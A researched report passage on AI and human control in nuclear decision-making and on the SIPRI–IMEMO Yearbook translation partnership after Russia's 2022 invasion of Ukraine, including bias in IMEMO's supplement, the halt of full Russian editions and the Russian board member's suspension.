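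The scope of the promise is also unclear. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision. "Informing" could include the software that sorts satellite data and decides which warnings an officer sees first, in which case the promise covers far more than the order to fire. Otherwise, the president might make the decision personally but base it on information that a machine had largely put together. Su and colleagues warned that people could gradually mistake a system's suggestions for their own judgement.

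Russia had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. In December 2024, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which left open the possibility of doing so later. In talks on conventional autonomous weapons, Russia rejected any discussion of forms and degrees of human involvement.

Some states without nuclear weapons objected for a different reason. They feared that a rule requiring a human decision would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. Their objection helped keep the rule out of the final version of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI.

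Su and colleagues therefore suggested starting with particular functions and behaviour instead of a single definition. Governments could identify the uses of AI they found most destabilising, and they could improve their crisis hotlines. They could also agree on rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules would help in a case like the lost drone near Murmansk, especially if they also applied to allies.

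The most ambitious proposal was an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues believed that no such weapon was yet in operation, so states would find a ban easier to accept than if they had to give up weapons they already had. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, since a state could otherwise claim that its weapon was conventional. Poseidon would be the hardest case, because Russia would have to give up a weapon that it has spent years developing and that cannot work as designed under constant human control.

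## The partnership after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine

IMEMO had not yet published the Russian edition of the 2021 Yearbook when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but it went ahead with the book. Alexander Dynkin signed the foreword to the supplement that July, and the launch took place on 3 November, almost certainly in 2022. SIPRI's announcement gives no year, but the supplement has a 2022 imprint and cites a speech Vladimir Putin made in August 2022.

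SIPRI said it was "pleased to launch" the edition in collaboration with IMEMO and did not mention the war. Alexey Arbatov opened the event with Feodor Voitolovsky, IMEMO's director, whom the Swedish Government had appointed to SIPRI's Governing Board the year before. Dynkin thanked the Swiss defence ministry for its "lasting support", much as he had in earlier years.

The 2021 Yearbook covered 2020, so its translators did not have to describe the invasion, but the supplement had to. Dynkin presented the supplement as endorsed by both institutes. His foreword in the English version says the brochure went out "under IMEMO and SIPRI vultures", presumably a mistranslation of the Russian word *grif*, which can mean either a vulture or an official stamp.

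### Two descriptions of the same war

Andrei Zagorski, Sergey Oznobishchev and Konstantin Bogdanov wrote the supplement's opening chapter, "Ukraine Crisis and the Russian Military Operation". They had little choice but to use the government's term for the invasion, because in March 2022 Russia had made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

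The three authors mostly attributed Russia's case to the officials who made it. They presented their list of Russia's aims, from protecting people in Donetsk and Luhansk to stopping NATO's advance, as a summary of "the official views of the Russian leadership". They added that the official aims had kept expanding as the fighting went on. They also recorded, without stating a conclusion, that on 18 February, six days before the invasion, Moscow was still dismissing the warnings as "propaganda, fakes and fiction".

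Despite the attribution, the chapter is not balanced. Its account of the fighting relies almost entirely on the Russian Defence Ministry and Russian news media. It mentions Bucha only as a suburb of Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied, and does not mention the civilians killed there. It gives the official Russian explanation for the loss of the cruiser *Moskva*, a fire on board, but omits Ukraine's statement that it had hit the ship with missiles. It also quotes Putin's claim that nearly 14,000 civilians had died in Donbas since 2014. United Nations estimates reached about 14,000 only by including soldiers and separatist fighters.

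Sometimes the bias is in the authors' own words. Describing April 2021, less than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion, they wrote that Western media "raised hue and cry" about Russian troops near Ukraine and that the "wave of speculation" later subsided.

They were more candid about Russian losses, pointing out that the Defence Ministry's figures excluded the forces of the Donetsk and Luhansk republics and apparently the National Guard. The ministry had published figures only twice, reporting 498 dead on 2 March and 1,351 on 25 March, and had given no new total by mid-August. The English text also shows signs of haste. In one passage, Mariupol is described as taken without resistance on 25 February and then as besieged until 20 May. The first city must be Melitopol.

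Arbatov's chapter on what might follow the New START treaty is the boldest in the book. He called the war "tragic events" and declined to discuss its origins. But he wrote that the draft treaties Russia had sent to the United States and NATO in December 2021 presented demands "in the form of ultimatum" and had abruptly interrupted promising talks on strategic stability. He also said Putin had "hinted transparently" at nuclear war in the speech announcing the invasion. Oznobishchev described the same draft treaties more gently, as requiring fundamental changes in American and NATO policy.

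The talks had begun in Geneva in 2021, and Arbatov explained why they would have been hard even without the war. The United States wanted to limit tactical nuclear weapons, which it and Russia keep in storage in peacetime. Inspectors cannot monitor these weapons by counting launchers, because almost all the launchers also fire conventional weapons. Inspectors would have to enter the storage sites, and Arbatov thought neither country trusted the other enough to allow it. Russia wanted the talks to cover conventional long-range weapons and missile defences too, but the United States had refused to limit its missile defences since 2002.

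Arbatov also returned to "entanglement", the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, which he had studied in 2017 with Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov. Many missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and a state under attack may not know which kind an incoming missile carries until it explodes.

SIPRI described the war quite differently to Russian readers. In its Russian summary of the 2024 Yearbook, SIPRI (2024) wrote of the "Russian-Ukrainian war" and of Russia's "aggression" against Ukraine. It also reported that the International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants for Putin and another Russian official over the deportation of Ukrainian children. SIPRI used the word "aggression" in a passage that also criticized the West, contrasting the West's unequivocal condemnation of Russia with the Western response to Israel's actions in Gaza.

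The summary of the 2023 Yearbook is a closer comparison because it covers 2022, the year of the fighting described in IMEMO's chapter. SIPRI (2023) stated that Russia had invaded Ukraine again in February 2022 and that its forces had systematically struck civilian sites. It added that they had also committed numerous war crimes, if the evidence collected by the United Nations was confirmed. Both summaries use *v Ukraine* for "in Ukraine", the form Ukrainians prefer, while Russian officials usually write *na Ukraine*, which many Ukrainians think makes their country sound like a region.

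### No later full edition on the list

In December 2025, the latest Russian edition and IMEMO supplement on SIPRI's list of full Yearbook translations were those for 2021. At the usual pace, the Russian edition of the 2022 Yearbook would have come out in autumn 2023 and the next one a year later. Neither institute appears to have announced an end to the project, but by December 2025 the gap was too long to look like an ordinary delay.

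The text of the 2022 Yearbook would have been an obstacle to a Russian edition. Smith (2022) wrote in *Introduction*, on the Yearbook's first page, that "Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and full-scale war ensued". IMEMO would have had to print that sentence in Moscow, at some legal risk, or ask SIPRI to accept different wording. The 2021 Yearbook was the last without this problem. This may be why the translations stopped, although neither institute has said so.

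A general loss of Swiss funding is a less likely explanation, because the Swiss defence ministry kept paying for translations into other languages, though it could have stopped paying for the Russian one. The table compares the full translations SIPRI lists with its short summaries in Russian.

| Yearbook | Full Russian edition | Full Ukrainian edition | Full Chinese edition | Russian summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
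| 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2021 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No |
| 2022 | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2023 | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Russian differs from the other two languages only in lacking the 2022 and 2023 editions. None of the three had a full translation of the 2024 or 2025 Yearbook by December 2025, but this may just be because translation takes a long time. The Chinese series also skipped the 2021 volume and then resumed, so one missing year does not necessarily mean that a partnership has broken down.

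The Ukrainian edition is the nearest equivalent to the Russian one. The Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, has translated the Yearbook since the 2000 volume, and the Swiss ministry funded the 2021 and 2022 editions. SIPRI reported that printed copies of the 2021 edition went to national authorities, leading universities and regional public libraries. The 2022 edition was the 23rd in Ukrainian, according to SIPRI. The Razumkov Centre's *ANNOUNCEMENT. Presentation of the Ukrainian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook 2022* (2023) invited the public to a discussion of it in Kyiv on 16 November 2023, co-hosted by the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. Ukraine therefore had the full 2022 Yearbook in its own language at about the time when a Russian edition would normally have appeared.

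The same ministry supported the Chinese translation of the 2022 Yearbook, as SIPRI acknowledged, and SIPRI thanked it again for the 2023 one.

### Short summaries in Russian

SIPRI has continued to publish in Russian. It issued its Yearbook summary in Russian and Ukrainian for the first time with the 2023 edition. It has published a Russian summary every year since, including one of the 2026 Yearbook, which came out in 14 languages according to SIPRI's *Past News and Events*.

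It is unclear who translates the Russian summaries. In 2023, SIPRI credited the Razumkov Centre with the Ukrainian version but named nobody for the Russian one. In its first notice about the 2025 summaries, SIPRI (2025) thanked partners for the Arabic, Catalan, Dutch, Spanish and Ukrainian texts, but again not for the Russian. IMEMO probably doesn't translate them, since the booklets cover Russian war crimes and the warrant for Putin's arrest.

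A Russian summary has a little over twenty pages of main text, so readers get the main figures and findings without most of the detailed analysis behind them. The 2024 booklet, for example, has two pages on the international governance of AI, cyberspace and outer space. But the summaries come out much sooner than IMEMO's full editions did. SIPRI released the 2024 Yearbook in June 2024 and announced the Russian summary before the end of the year (SIPRI, 2024).

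SIPRI also states a new purpose for its translated summaries, describing those in all languages as part of its "efforts to counter disinformation". The joint edition had mainly given Russian officials and specialists a technical reference book they could read easily.

### What IMEMO publishes now

IMEMO's researchers still write in English about nuclear weapons. IMEMO lists a 2023 article by Alexander Savelyev on nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and missile defence, and a 2025 article by Bogdanov called "Do Not Invite Disaster". Both appeared in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow foreign-policy journal. Foreign readers can still read work by some of the supplement's contributors, but no longer in a book that SIPRI distributes.

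IMEMO has also issued a *Strategic Review 2025* with MGIMO University, which belongs to the Russian Foreign Ministry. There is no good evidence that the two institutions meant it as a successor to the supplement, though it has a similar subject and is also dated by year.

### Feodor Voitolovsky's seat on the board

The Swedish Government appointed Voitolovsky to SIPRI's Governing Board in April 2021. He was the only Russian member, since Vladimir Baranovsky had already left. Voitolovsky had joined IMEMO in 2003 and become its director in 2017. He had also sat on an advisory board of Russia's Security Council since 2015, which SIPRI (2021) disclosed when it welcomed him. In the same announcement, he praised SIPRI for its "balanced positions" on sensitive subjects such as regional conflicts.

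His ties to the Russian state were therefore publicly known when he was chosen, and the invasion made them much harder to defend. *SIPRI*, an undated article on the Swedish news site Globalbar, reported that he had expressed support for the war while on the board and that SIPRI had suspended his participation, which the headline called a "pause".

SIPRI's *Annual Review 2022* (2023) still listed him as a board member, but the *Annual Review 2023* (2024) did not. The earlier listing is consistent with the reported suspension, because the government appoints the board and SIPRI may have been able to stop him taking part without being able to end his membership. It is not public whether he resigned, reached the end of a term or lost the seat.

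SIPRI's *Governing Board* page of June 2026 lists nine members, none of them Russian. Four had joined since the 2024 list, including Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN human rights chief, and Nathalie Tocci, an Italian foreign-policy scholar. The Swedish Government therefore had several chances to appoint another Russian but did not.

### Whether to keep contact

Dan Smith argued for dialogue in SIPRI's review of 2022, writing that the need for international cooperation on security was "greater than ever", although governments were less willing to pursue it than they had been for decades. His argument was general, but it also applies to SIPRI's link with IMEMO. Russia and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, and a future treaty between them would need Russian specialists who understand how to count and inspect weapons. Arbatov's chapter is good evidence that IMEMO still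 had such specialists in 2022, and that at least one was willing to criticise Moscow's diplomacy in print.

In 2022 ALLEA, the federation of European academies of science, opposed ties with Russian state institutions and suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies because it doubted that they could act independently of their governments. IMEMO is part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, so this objection applies to it directly, and its director's reported support for the war strengthened the objection. ALLEA (2022) aimed the suspension only at institutions, though it accepted that there might be unintended effects on individual scientists.

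The University of the Arctic (UArctic), an international network of universities and research institutes, tried to limit that harm. It paused work with Russian institutions in April 2022. After reviewing the decision in November 2023, UArctic still allowed its researchers to write to individual Russian colleagues within its research networks.

SIPRI has ended up in a similar position, whether or not it planned to. In April 2022, six weeks after the invasion, it published a paper on hypersonic missiles by its researcher Kolja Brockmann and Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO. Topychkanov may still be an associate of both institutes. But SIPRI lists no new joint edition, and its board has no Russian member.

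The case against contact is strongest for the board seat. The board takes strategic decisions about SIPRI's research, which now includes the war, and a supporter of the invasion who advised Russia's Security Council could probably not take part in them without damaging SIPRI's credibility. A new joint edition would raise a narrower problem, because SIPRI would need an assurance that its text would appear unchanged in Moscow, and Russian law would probably prevent IMEMO from giving one. Contact between individual researchers avoids both problems, although the Russian participants would still have to be careful about what they wrote.
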